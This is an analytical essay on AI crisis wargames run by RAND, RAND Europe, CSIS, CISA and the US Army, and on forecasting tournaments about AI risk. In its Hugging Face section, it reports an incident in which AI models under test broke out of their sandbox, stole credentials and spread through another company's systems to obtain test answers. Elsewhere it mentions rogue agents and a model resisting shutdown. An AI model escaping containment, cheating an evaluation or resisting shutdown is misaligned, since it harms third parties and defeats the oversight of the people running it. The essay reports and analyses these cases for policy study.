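| Think tanks and charities | 7 |
| University courses | 7 |
| Other training courses | 6 |
| Student groups | 6 |
| AI companies | 4 |
| Academic groups | 3 |
| Insurance companies | 2 |
| Other | 3 |

The list has no separate category for government officials. Groups heard about the game by word of mouth, mostly in circles already interested in AI risk. The four games for AI companies are a useful start, but staff who play only with colleagues do not meet regulators or critics. These games therefore provide little evidence of whether an exercise can bring opponents together.

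The paper best documents how the facilitators changed their own minds. They became much more worried that an AI race could lead to a direct military conflict. They also grew more willing to accept China "winning" the race, provided that an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. They now consider an agreement that protects both democratic and non-democratic governments critical to a good outcome. Each had facilitated at least 15 games, far more than any normal player will attend. But AI advanced enormously between 2020 and 2024, so some of the change might have happened without the game.

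### What RAND's players lacked

RAND wants to know what officials would need in an AI crisis. It concentrates on crises because, as Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, the effects of AGI are so uncertain that US policy will probably develop more through particular incidents than through laws passed in advance.

Two other reports cover different crises. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a race with China, and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a pandemic.

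| Scenario | Runs | Crisis | What players said they lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year. An American company then says it has AGI and asks for government support. | A way to check technical claims, and a framework for working with AI companies |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | A cyberattack of unknown origin kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Uncontrolled AI agents turn out to be responsible. | Fast attribution, resilient infrastructure, and a plan for shutting down infected systems |
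| Viral Uplift | 10 | An AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. | Above all, better biological surveillance and early warning |

Girven also listed Cyber Surprise among the scenarios RAND would report on. The three reports in the table cover 20 of the hundreds of simulations RAND has held.

The Robot Insurgency players disagreed about what to do mainly because they did not know who had attacked. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help within days to lock down networks before the agents spread. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its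 close cooperation. This is probably the most useful finding in RAND's reports for anyone building a coalition on AI risk, because the choice of partners depended on the technical question of who had attacked.

The players looked for steps that would help no matter who was responsible for the crisis. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. They did not know which infrastructure to unplug first, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They also did not know whether the government could switch off only the riskiest machines. Some suggested building physical shutdown switches into products, but in the two sessions that worked backwards from the crisis, players also raised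 concerns about security and civil rights.

Much of what the players wanted would depend on companies. They pointed out that most AI talent works in the private sector and that the government would need information from whoever owned the affected networks. The four sessions had 50 players. Of these, 17 were current or former officials, 11 of them in one session made up entirely of officials, and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. The participant table has no category for company staff, and RAND looked for its outside analysts in universities and think tanks. Someone from an AI company could have told the players whether the partnership they wanted was realistic and what the company would ask for in return.

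In Two Moonshots, participants heard the same briefing and drew opposite conclusions. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. Predd and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to whether the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage. This question is a crux, meaning that its answer would bring the two sides closer. Finding it was an achievement for a two-hour session, but the players had no means of answering it. They did often agree on helping AI companies with capital and looser energy rules, which would speed up AI progress, so organisers cannot count on a crisis game to win support for caution.

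The Viral Uplift players debated whether AI makes existing biological threats worse or changes them fundamentally, and whether governments should restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. Better disease surveillance would help under any of these views, which may be why it was the top priority. People can sometimes agree on a measure while still disagreeing about AI.

All these lists share a weakness, because RAND asks players what they wish they had without giving them a budget. A player in the role of a minister can have better disease surveillance, backup power systems and a new team of AI analysts, while a real minister would have to choose among them.

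Smith and colleagues name six sources of gifts, besides Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, that helped pay for the Robot Insurgency work: Good Ventures, Longview, Founders Pledge, DALHAP Investments, Ergo Impact and the foundation Charlottes och Fredriks Stiftelse.

### Three European cabinets and FlowGPT

RAND Europe ran the same format in Germany, the Netherlands and France with the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and Mila (an AI research institute in Quebec). They wanted to give senior officials practical experience of the problems described in the 2026 International AI Safety Report. About 45 to 60 officials took part across the three countries. Shamir and colleagues published the findings in July 2026.

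When criminals exploit FlowGPT, the exercise's fictional AI model, the obvious response is to put pressure on its developer, which the cabinet has backed as a national champion. Acting against the company would mean admitting a failure of governance and accepting the political and economic consequences of damaging a strategic asset. The ministers also cannot reliably measure how dangerous the model is. They depend on risk assessments that the developer provides voluntarily, and the developer has a reason to play down the danger.

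Officials also disagreed about when the attacks became a national crisis. The cyber agency routinely handles rises in cyberattacks, and nobody had defined when a rise would stop being routine.

The competitor's model in the second turn is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. The cabinet cannot switch off copies on thousands of private machines, so players had to think about protecting the targets. Their proposals included simulating attacks on critical systems to find weak points. They also had to decide whether to share intelligence about the attacks only with a few trusted allies or more broadly, possibly even with adversaries. Players also discussed how the money and political attention brought by the crisis could be used for lasting preparations.

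Participants named six priorities:

- **Thresholds.** Governments should agree in advance what turns an AI incident into a national crisis.
- **Cyberdefence reviews.** National agencies should find out how exposed government systems and critical infrastructure are. Without this, the players could not decide what to protect first.
- **Independent evaluation.** Governments need their own technical experts, so that they do not have to rely on the developer's account of its model.
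- **Targeted communication.** Officials thought that specific, practical advice for the people most at risk was more useful than a general warning or silence.
- **International frameworks.** These have to start working quickly, because negotiating one during the crisis took too long.
- **Information from developers.** Governments should arrange a regular flow of it, and can use public funding and procurement as leverage.

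The case for thresholds is the most convincing, because the organisers saw that without clear triggers, officials spent time debating what they were facing when they should have been responding. The exercise gives weaker support for the international priority. Each session involved only one country's cabinet, so the officials were negotiating with allies who were not present. They are probably right that such talks are slow, but they already knew that before the exercise. The advice about leverage also depends on the scenario, and it suits a government that funds its own AI company better than one whose hospitals and ministries use a foreign model.

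All three groups of officials say they need a threshold, but they still do not have one. The next step could be a joint session in which officials from the three countries draft one, specifying which agency confirms the attacks, how many hospitals have to be affected, and what each government does on the first day. The session would either produce a text or show why the governments cannot agree, and either result would be more useful than a fourth list of priorities.

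### Members of Congress against an artificial Beijing

On 21 July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a game for members of the US House of Representatives committees on homeland security and on China. According to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026), CSIS wanted to give lawmakers a sense of the trade-offs and uncertainty in a fast-moving conflict. The players included Republicans Eli Crane, Michael Guest and Michael McCaul, and Democrats Shri Thanedar and Pablo José Hernández. General support to CSIS paid for the event, according to its announcement, *Opening Remarks* (2026).

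CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a three-round game in which lawmakers played against an AI agent representing China. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The scenario began in the summer of 2027, with Chinese forces effectively quarantining Taiwan, and each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. The lawmakers first spread their defences widely, so the agent concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days. The lawmakers then protected the main transport hubs, and the agent added attacks on the commercial software that connects shippers, terminals and the military. In the final round, the agent attacked undefended AI systems that forecast demand and schedule cargo, corrupting the information that people use to make decisions.

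A defender who has to protect ten targets will always leave something exposed to an attacker who moves second. This is partly a result of the game's rules, but much of cyberdefence works the same way. Lawmakers who have lost a port this way in the game may remember it better than a briefing. CSIS goes too far when it says the game demonstrated how well a trained agent can mimic Beijing, because nobody compared the agent's moves with what Chinese commanders would have done in the same position. CSIS points out that the moves resembled real Chinese operations, but it had trained the agent on such operations.

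The output was again a set of recommendations. CSIS asked Congress to pass a long-term reauthorisation of a law on sharing information about cyberattacks, extend cybersecurity grants for states and cities until 2035, and restore a centre through which states and cities share warnings. It also asked for more funding for games with AI agents and suggested testing bills against such an agent while drafting them. CSIS built the agent, so it has a stake in the last two proposals, although trying out a bill on a simulated opponent seems easy and sensible.

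The lawmakers' conclusions were not the same. In the House Committee on Homeland Security's statement, *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026), McCaul called for a decisive American lead in the AI race. He also told a reporter that Taiwan was badly prepared and that the United States should explore including cyber weapons in its foreign military sales. In the statement, he praised the game for making the committees consider cyber a front line of war, but he had told the players much the same in his opening remarks. His public comments are not evidence that the game changed his mind, though it may have changed the minds of others in the room.

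The session brought Republicans and Democrats together for an afternoon, a modest achievement in Congress. But they had a common enemy, and both committees were already working on the threat. A game in which an American company had caused the damage would have been a harder test of whether the parties could agree. DiMolfetta's *Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn* (2026) describes another Taiwan exercise. Its organisers also concluded with advice for Washington, saying it should prepare for cyberattacks that disrupt civilian services and put pressure on Taiwan without starting an open war.

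### Exercises that led to joint work

CISA's two exercises in 2024 had the narrower purpose of finding out how companies and governments should share information during an attack on an AI system, and where their plans for one fell short. Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia joined the first exercise, held in June at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that participants said afterwards that an attack on an AI system would need a different playbook from an ordinary hack.

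CISA set out to write that playbook. It used the second exercise to test a draft with AI companies and with critical infrastructure operators that were introducing AI into their systems, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. The agency also made the scenarios available for others to use. This is one of the best examples of an AI exercise contributing to a joint product. The people who would have to follow the playbook could try it out first, and CISA could use their objections to revise it. It also helped that the task was fairly uncontroversial, since a company gives up much less by sharing information about an attack than by promising to suspend its own model. The exercise doesn't show whether companies will follow the playbook in a real emergency, or whether following it would limit the damage.

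To speed up the US Army's adoption of AI, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll hosted an exercise in September 2025 with about 15 chief executives, whose companies were together worth more than $15 trillion. The exercise launched Project ARIA to deliver AI models to units in the field, automate the Army's planning and budgeting, and use AI to manage supplies.

The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes a second exercise, a half-day session on defending the Army's networks, held at the Pentagon on 27 April 2026 with 14 senior executives. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation, designed the scenario. During a crisis in the Indo-Pacific, an enemy's AI attacks Army networks continuously and adapts faster than human defenders can respond. The Army asked the executives which existing tools could help.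 They also discussed how to deceive hostile AI agents and which parts of the defence could eventually run without people. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the Army's cyber command, took away 19 points for improvement, none of which was a specific product.

Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) reports that the Army planned afterwards to begin testing two sets of AI tools and to run pilots lasting 30 to 90 days. Pilots with deadlines are easier to check than recommendations, but these were still plans when the Army announced them. Project ARIA is the firmer result, though a secretary who can summon 15 chief executives might well have launched it without a game.

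The Army's partners also had an unusually simple reason to cooperate, since the Army wants to buy AI tools and many of the companies sell them. The twelve named companies included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Anthropic was not among them, though two participants asked to stay anonymous. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so politics may have affected who was invited. The Army's exercises make cooperation on using AI more likely, but cooperation on limiting it is much harder because companies would have to give up sales.

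### The companies prepare for a backlash

AI companies also run their own exercises. Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately working through what would happen if an AI catastrophe turned the public and politicians against them, as Curi reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (2026). They consider a cyberattack that cuts off banking, internet access, or even power and water the most likely event. Many industry insiders expected a major event within six to 12 months. OpenAI confirmed that it holds preparedness exercises on a range of scenarios but said it does not treat those scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

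According to Curi, the planners assumed that Democrats, strengthened by the midterm elections, would move fast to shut down AI. They expected the attempt to run into trouble because much of the economy now depends on building AI infrastructure and people can already download many open-weight models. The companies mainly raced to educate members of Congress. Executives knew that regulation could not pass at the time, but they wanted to shape the laws that politicians would turn to after a catastrophe.

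This is a shrewd reading of how policy changes, and it fits Haas's view that leaders often need a crisis before they turn to specialists. RAND expects the same of AI policy. If Haas and RAND are right, whoever has a draft ready immediately after the attack will have a lot of influence, and the companies intend to have one. Lawmakers should welcome the companies' technical knowledge, but an exercise whose planners fear a revolt against their own industry is likely to favour laws the industry would accept.

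The companies and their critics might still agree on some measures, such as a kill switch for advanced AI. A bill that would require one has support from both parties and from parts of the industry. Some of RAND's Robot Insurgency players wanted something similar but doubted it would work, and experts have questioned whether turning off all AI systems is feasible. A joint exercise could test the idea in detail, including which systems the switch covers, who may use it, and what happens to a hospital that depends on one of them. If the companies rehearse this alone, Congress will have to rely on them for the answers.

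### The attack on Hugging Face

On the day of the CSIS game, OpenAI announced that its models had carried out a real cyberattack. While taking a cybersecurity test, the models broke out of the closed environment meant to contain them and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, reconstructs the attack from the two companies' statements and a paper about the test.

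The agent got in through a malicious dataset that ran code on one of Hugging Face's machines. It collected passwords and other credentials, then spread through several internal systems over a weekend. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July, Hugging Face said that an autonomous agent had carried out many thousands of actions, but that the company did not yet know which AI model the agent used. Five days later, OpenAI said the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

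RAND's players had predicted this difficulty quite well. They wanted a fast way to trace an AI agent to its owner and to tell an accident from an intentional attack. Hugging Face could tell what kind of attacker it faced but not whose it was. In a worse attack, five days would be a very long time. In RAND's game, agents are taking over factories by the second turn, which is set only a week after the first.

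The European officials had worried about depending on the developer's account, and the public did depend on OpenAI's to learn which models were responsible and that their safeguards had been lowered. To its credit, OpenAI came forward within a week of the disclosure, but a company that expected a lawsuit or a ban might have waited. The officials' requests for a regular flow of information from developers and for independent experts therefore look stronger now than when they made them.

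The comparison is limited because nobody died, no government had to decide whether to mobilise, and the agent's motive turned out to be trivial. The incident therefore provides little evidence about whether ministers would blame China too quickly, which was the most dangerous possibility in RAND's game.

Hugging Face faced a difficulty quite different from the FlowGPT scenario. When it began to investigate, it asked leading commercial models for help, but their safeguards blocked the work because analysing an attack can look like preparing one. It then turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run on its own computers, as Axios reported in *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). The European cabinets had faced an open-weight model with few safeguards as a threat, but Hugging Face used such a model for defence. An exercise in which everybody plays a minister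 can easily miss this, though someone playing the head of security at a victim company might have raised it early. This defensive use matters for policy because the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models at the time.

A case from South Korea involves someone more like the criminals in the FlowGPT story. Curi describes a hacker from China who allegedly used Chinese AI models, including DeepSeek, to steal data from tens of thousands of bank customers, then asked Anthropic's Claude Code to help find places to sell it. Because the hacker used models from more than one developer and more than one country, pressure on a single company, which was the ministers' best option in the first turn, would probably not have been enough.

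The exercises were more useful for anticipating what people would lack once AI agents broke into a company than for predicting that agents could do it, which didn't require a game. A paper of May 2026 had already described ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's models later cheated on, in which AI agents try to turn 898 real software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded 120 times. Barry (2026) writes in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that such tests and expert assessments had led the research group Epoch AI to expect that leading models could carry out this kind of attack.

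## How are group forecasts made, and do they narrow disagreement about AI?

Group forecasting is a more formal way to use expert assessments like those that Epoch AI relied on. Participants put probabilities on future events, explain their reasons to each other, and find out later how far off they were. Organisers hope that debating with probabilities will help participants either reach closer agreement or learn exactly why they disagree. Forecasters have learned a good deal about why they disagree on AI risk, but discussion has hardly changed their views.

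### From a question to a score

Forecasters need a question with a defined event and a deadline, so that somebody will be able to answer it later. For example, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock co-founded, asked how likely AI was to cause an event before the end of 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. "Will AI cause a disaster?" would be too vague, because two people could watch the same events and still disagree about the answer.

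Small differences in a question's wording can decide the answer. In the same survey, the institute asked when the United States, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed on 10 June 2026, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This did not count because Anthropic had already released both. A coalition faces the same problem when it writes a trigger for joint action. If its members had promised to meet "when a government restricts the release of a model", the suspension would not have obliged them to meet.

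A question can also measure the wrong thing even when it has a clear answer. In 2025 the institute reported that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. It had asked what percentage of its panel would choose "rapid" as the best description at the end of 2030. The institute had a reasonable motive for this wording, since a vote can be scored and "rapid progress" is a matter of opinion. But a forecaster who was sure that progress would be slow, and expected a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid" anyway, would have given nearly the same answer. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, argued that many respondents had probably misread the question, and recommended also asking for the probability directly. The institute corrected its wording but maintained that its main findings stood.

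Participants then write down their probabilities and reasons, ideally before they see anyone else's. The answer format matters a lot when the probabilities are small. In a survey of the public, people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when researchers asked for odds, such as one in ten million, than when they asked for percentages. This finding came up in the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, where an employee guessed that the format would affect experts and experienced forecasters less. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could still matter.

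Participants can revise their forecasts after reading each other's reasons. The organisers combine the final numbers and score them once the answer is known. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event happens, a forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and a forecast of 0.3 scores 0.49. Lower scores are better, and someone who always forecasts 0.5 scores 0.25. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that in October 2025 the best human forecasters averaged 0.081 on the institute's benchmark and the AI model GPT-4.5 averaged 0.101.

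Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but reports *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

This is lowest when *p* equals *q*, so anyone who exaggerates to alarm or reassure people should expect a worse score.

It takes many questions for scores to separate good forecasters from lucky ones. If some events each have a 70 per cent chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70 per cent will average a Brier score of 0.21, and one who says 60 per cent will average 0.22 (lower is better). That difference stands out clearly from chance only after more than 300 independent questions. Very small probabilities are even harder to tell apart. If an event does not happen, forecasts of 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent both score almost zero, although one is ten times the other. Prizes also cannot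 reward a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be alive to receive them.

### One number from two opinions

Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of an AI catastrophe this century at 1 per cent and a worried forecaster puts it at 20 per cent. Their arithmetic mean is 10.5 per cent. Another common method is to convert both forecasts to odds, take the geometric mean, and convert back. The odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 4, so

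√(1/99 × 1/4) ≈ 0.050, and 0.050 / 1.050 ≈ 4.8 per cent

A government that had decided to act if the forecast reached 5 per cent would act on one of these numbers but not the other, even though both summarise the same two opinions.

Whether the arithmetic mean or the geometric mean of the odds is the better way to combine forecasts depends on why the forecasters disagree. Suppose one puts the risk at 20 per cent and another at 1 per cent. If one of them has the right theory and nobody can tell which, the arithmetic mean is correct, because each figure has an even chance of being right. If both are making noisy estimates from similar evidence, and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the geometric mean of the odds is probably closer. The two methods also give extreme views very different weight. If the lower forecast drops from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, the arithmetic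 mean falls only from 10.5 to 10.0 per cent, while the geometric method's result falls from 4.8 to 0.5 per cent. Organisers should therefore choose a method before they see the forecasts, so that they cannot pick the result they prefer.

The Forecasting Research Institute mostly reports medians, which are not affected by how far the highest and lowest answers are from the rest. Combining forecasts generally improves accuracy, but a coalition has to be careful with any combined number on AI risk because it can hide disagreement. Neither forecaster in the example believes the combined figure of 4.8 per cent, so neither has a reason to defend a policy based on it.

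### Cruxes and triggers

A more useful step is to find out what would change the two forecasters' minds. Suppose they consider whether an independent laboratory will show, before 2030, that an AI model can copy itself to other computers and resist being shut down. This could be their crux. Each of them gives three probabilities:

| | Chance that the crux event happens | Risk of catastrophe if it does | Risk if it doesn't | Overall risk |
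|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried forecaster | 50% | 35% | 5% | 20% |
| Sceptic | 2% | 30% | 0.4% | about 1% |

Each forecaster's overall risk estimate is an average of the risk if the event happens and the risk if it doesn't, weighted by how likely they think each outcome is. For the worried forecaster it is 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 5% = 20%. For the sceptic it is 0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 0.4% ≈ 1%. If the sceptic gave the event a 50% chance and changed nothing else, their overall estimate would rise to about 15%. The two therefore disagree mostly about how likely the event is, since their estimates of the risk if it happens are close (35% and 30%).

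They could therefore agree today on what to do in that case. For example, the companies could promise to stop training larger models for 90 days while two other laboratories check the result. The sceptic gives up little, because the promise will probably never apply. The worried forecaster gets protection in the cases that account for 17.5 of the 20 percentage points of risk. A coalition needs agreed triggers like this one, which both can accept without conceding the argument.

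The arrangement has weaknesses. The worried forecaster still sees a 5 per cent risk even if the event never happens, which is very high for a catastrophe, and may reasonably fear that the laboratory's discovery would come too late. When the promise applies, a company will also have a reason to dispute whether the model "really" resisted, so the definition has to be strict enough to settle the question.

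*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found a different kind of disagreement, in which experts differed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy and less about how soon it would arrive. In the table, such people would have similar numbers in the first column and different ones in the second. The arrival of capable AI would not bring their views closer, so they would need to look for a crux among its early effects.

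### The persuasion tournament

The institute's largest attempt to narrow disagreement was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It had 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. Participants forecast alone, then discussed the questions with only fellow experts or fellow superforecasters, then worked in mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning. The organisers said in the recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, that teams would write explanations to move other people's views in the right direction. The tournament offered prize money for doing this well.

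The median forecasts for 2100 were still far apart at the end. The figures for AI alone come from *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
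| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.4% |

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the results, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially about distant events, where they would not soon be proved wrong. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. This is decent evidence of bias among the worried, but little evidence of whether the sceptics were any better, since they could also hold to low forecasts without expecting to be proved wrong before 2100.

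The format may be partly to blame. Participants who commented on the institute's announcement described large teams of mostly anonymous usernames and waits of over a week for feedback. One needed about 90 minutes for a single early forecast. Another kept wanting to set up calls because they had never seen a written comment thread change anyone's mind on something so complicated. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters.

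About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9 per cent of superforecasters. So the tournament partly compared a community that already worried about AI with one that didn't, and the gap between their forecasts may be a poor guide to what AI specialists in general believed.

Even if the two sides had converged, it might have been on a worse answer. On a question about computing for AI in 2030, the experts' forecasts started much higher than the superforecasters' and fell by more than the superforecasters' rose. Given how much companies have since spent on AI, the experts probably moved in the wrong direction.

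In the tournament, the participants who were most and least worried about AI gave similar answers on 45 shorter-run indicators. This agreement is encouraging for a coalition in some ways, but it also makes cruxes hard to find, because two people who expect the same things over the next few years will not learn much about their dispute from what happens in that time.

### Twenty-two people looking for a crux

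In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with a much smaller group, which avoided some of the tournament's practical problems. The institute chose the 22 participants because they disagreed. The worried group, all experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates as much as possible.

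Again neither side moved much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that one of the best cruxes found would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. The invented pair above started 19 points apart and would end up about five apart whatever happened. Real forecasters move much less because they spread their reasons over many questions, so no single answer counts for much.

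Measuring disagreement in percentage points understates some changes in the sceptics' views. If an event raised a sceptic's estimate of the risk from 0.12 to 1.2 per cent, the estimate would be ten times higher and the sceptic might well support different policies, but the 20-point gap between the two sides would narrow by only about one point. Organisers who want a coalition should therefore ask both sides what they would do after the event, as well as what they would believe.

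The groups' forecasts were closer over a longer period. The sceptics saw a 30 per cent chance, and the worried group a 40 per cent chance, that AI would have severely bad effects on humanity within a thousand years. This broad category included extinction, a large fall in population and very low wellbeing. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) calls the result surprising, and it is evidence against the idea that sceptics consider the whole subject science fiction. It would still be hard to base a treaty on this result, because a person who expects trouble in the year 2600 can sensibly support research now and oppose almost every restriction.

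The study was later published in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), with a subtitle that describes it as an exploration of the "limits" of adversarial collaboration. That description seems fair, since the participants had good incentives, plenty of time and a shared method, and ministers would not have all of these.

### AI overtakes the forecasters

By 2025 the institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. On AI, both groups had badly underestimated progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened:

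| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the Olympiad result is scored as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters get a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts get 0.84. Both are far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored.

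The evidence doesn't show that the worried experts were also right about AI risk. The four outcomes all reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so misjudging them was closer to one mistake than to four. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, partly because both groups were far too optimistic about green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air. The institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term risk. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but neither beat a simple rule that continued existing trends.

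Forecasts made since then have also become outdated quickly. In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. Experts surveyed in August and September 2025 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025) gave a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In November 2026 Levent Alpöge proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, with Anthropic's Claude. Volunteer mathematicians certified the proof within a day, according to Linford's *Open checking certifies a Riemann proof made with Claude* (2026).

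Few people who gave a 60 per cent chance of a proof by 2040 can have expected one in 2026, about 14 months later, though their forecast did not rule it out. The forecasting site Metaculus has a similar question with stricter conditions, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024). In mid-2026 its median answer was December 2035, based on only 17 people's forecasts. The question requires the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof, so a proof that a mathematician found with Claude may not count. Forecasters on the two sites were therefore predicting different events, though a newspaper would describe both in the same words.

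AI sometimes came close to the panel's forecasts while the survey was still open. In April and May 2026, experts estimated how long a software task AI could complete with 80 per cent success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. Their median was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. If a coalition bases its triggers on last year's expert forecast, AI may pass them before the members sign.

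### What the expert panel thinks now

The panel provides the best evidence that experts' and superforecasters' views can move closer together. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 of them repeated a forecast from nine months earlier about AI's impact by 2040. On the scale they used, 8 is a technology as important as electricity and 9 is one comparable to agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which narrowed the gap from 0.36 to 0.17. The superforecasters now expect some milestones slightly earlier than the experts do. For example, their median year for artificial general intelligence, if it arrives this century, is 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts.

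LEAP is a survey without the tournament's months of team debate, so the change most likely came from developments in AI over those nine months. If so, those developments changed the superforecasters' minds more than arguments had. This explanation is uncertain, because about three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast. LEAP also recruits a wider range of experts than the tournament did, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reported few differences between experts and superforecasters from the start. Part of the gap seen in the tournament may have disappeared because the institute asked different experts.

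The risk survey of May and June 2026 shows considerable agreement between experts and superforecasters about smaller-scale harm. The median expert put the chance of the event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050 at 62 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 70 per cent. The public gave 35 per cent. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

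The institute also asked for conditional forecasts of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. These are the experts' medians:

| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
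| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is riskier because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a huge one, which is close to disagreeing about whether coalitions will form in time.

As with other conditional forecasts, the difference does not prove that slowing AI down would cut the risk by a factor of five, since progress could be slow because of a treaty or because of a war over Taiwan. People who accept the same forecasts could also disagree about whether to slow down, because rapid progress is expected to bring benefits too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the same kind of rapid progress reduces deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS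 and malaria in 2050 to 500,000, compared with 1.65 million if progress is slow, and adds ten years to American life expectancy in 2100.

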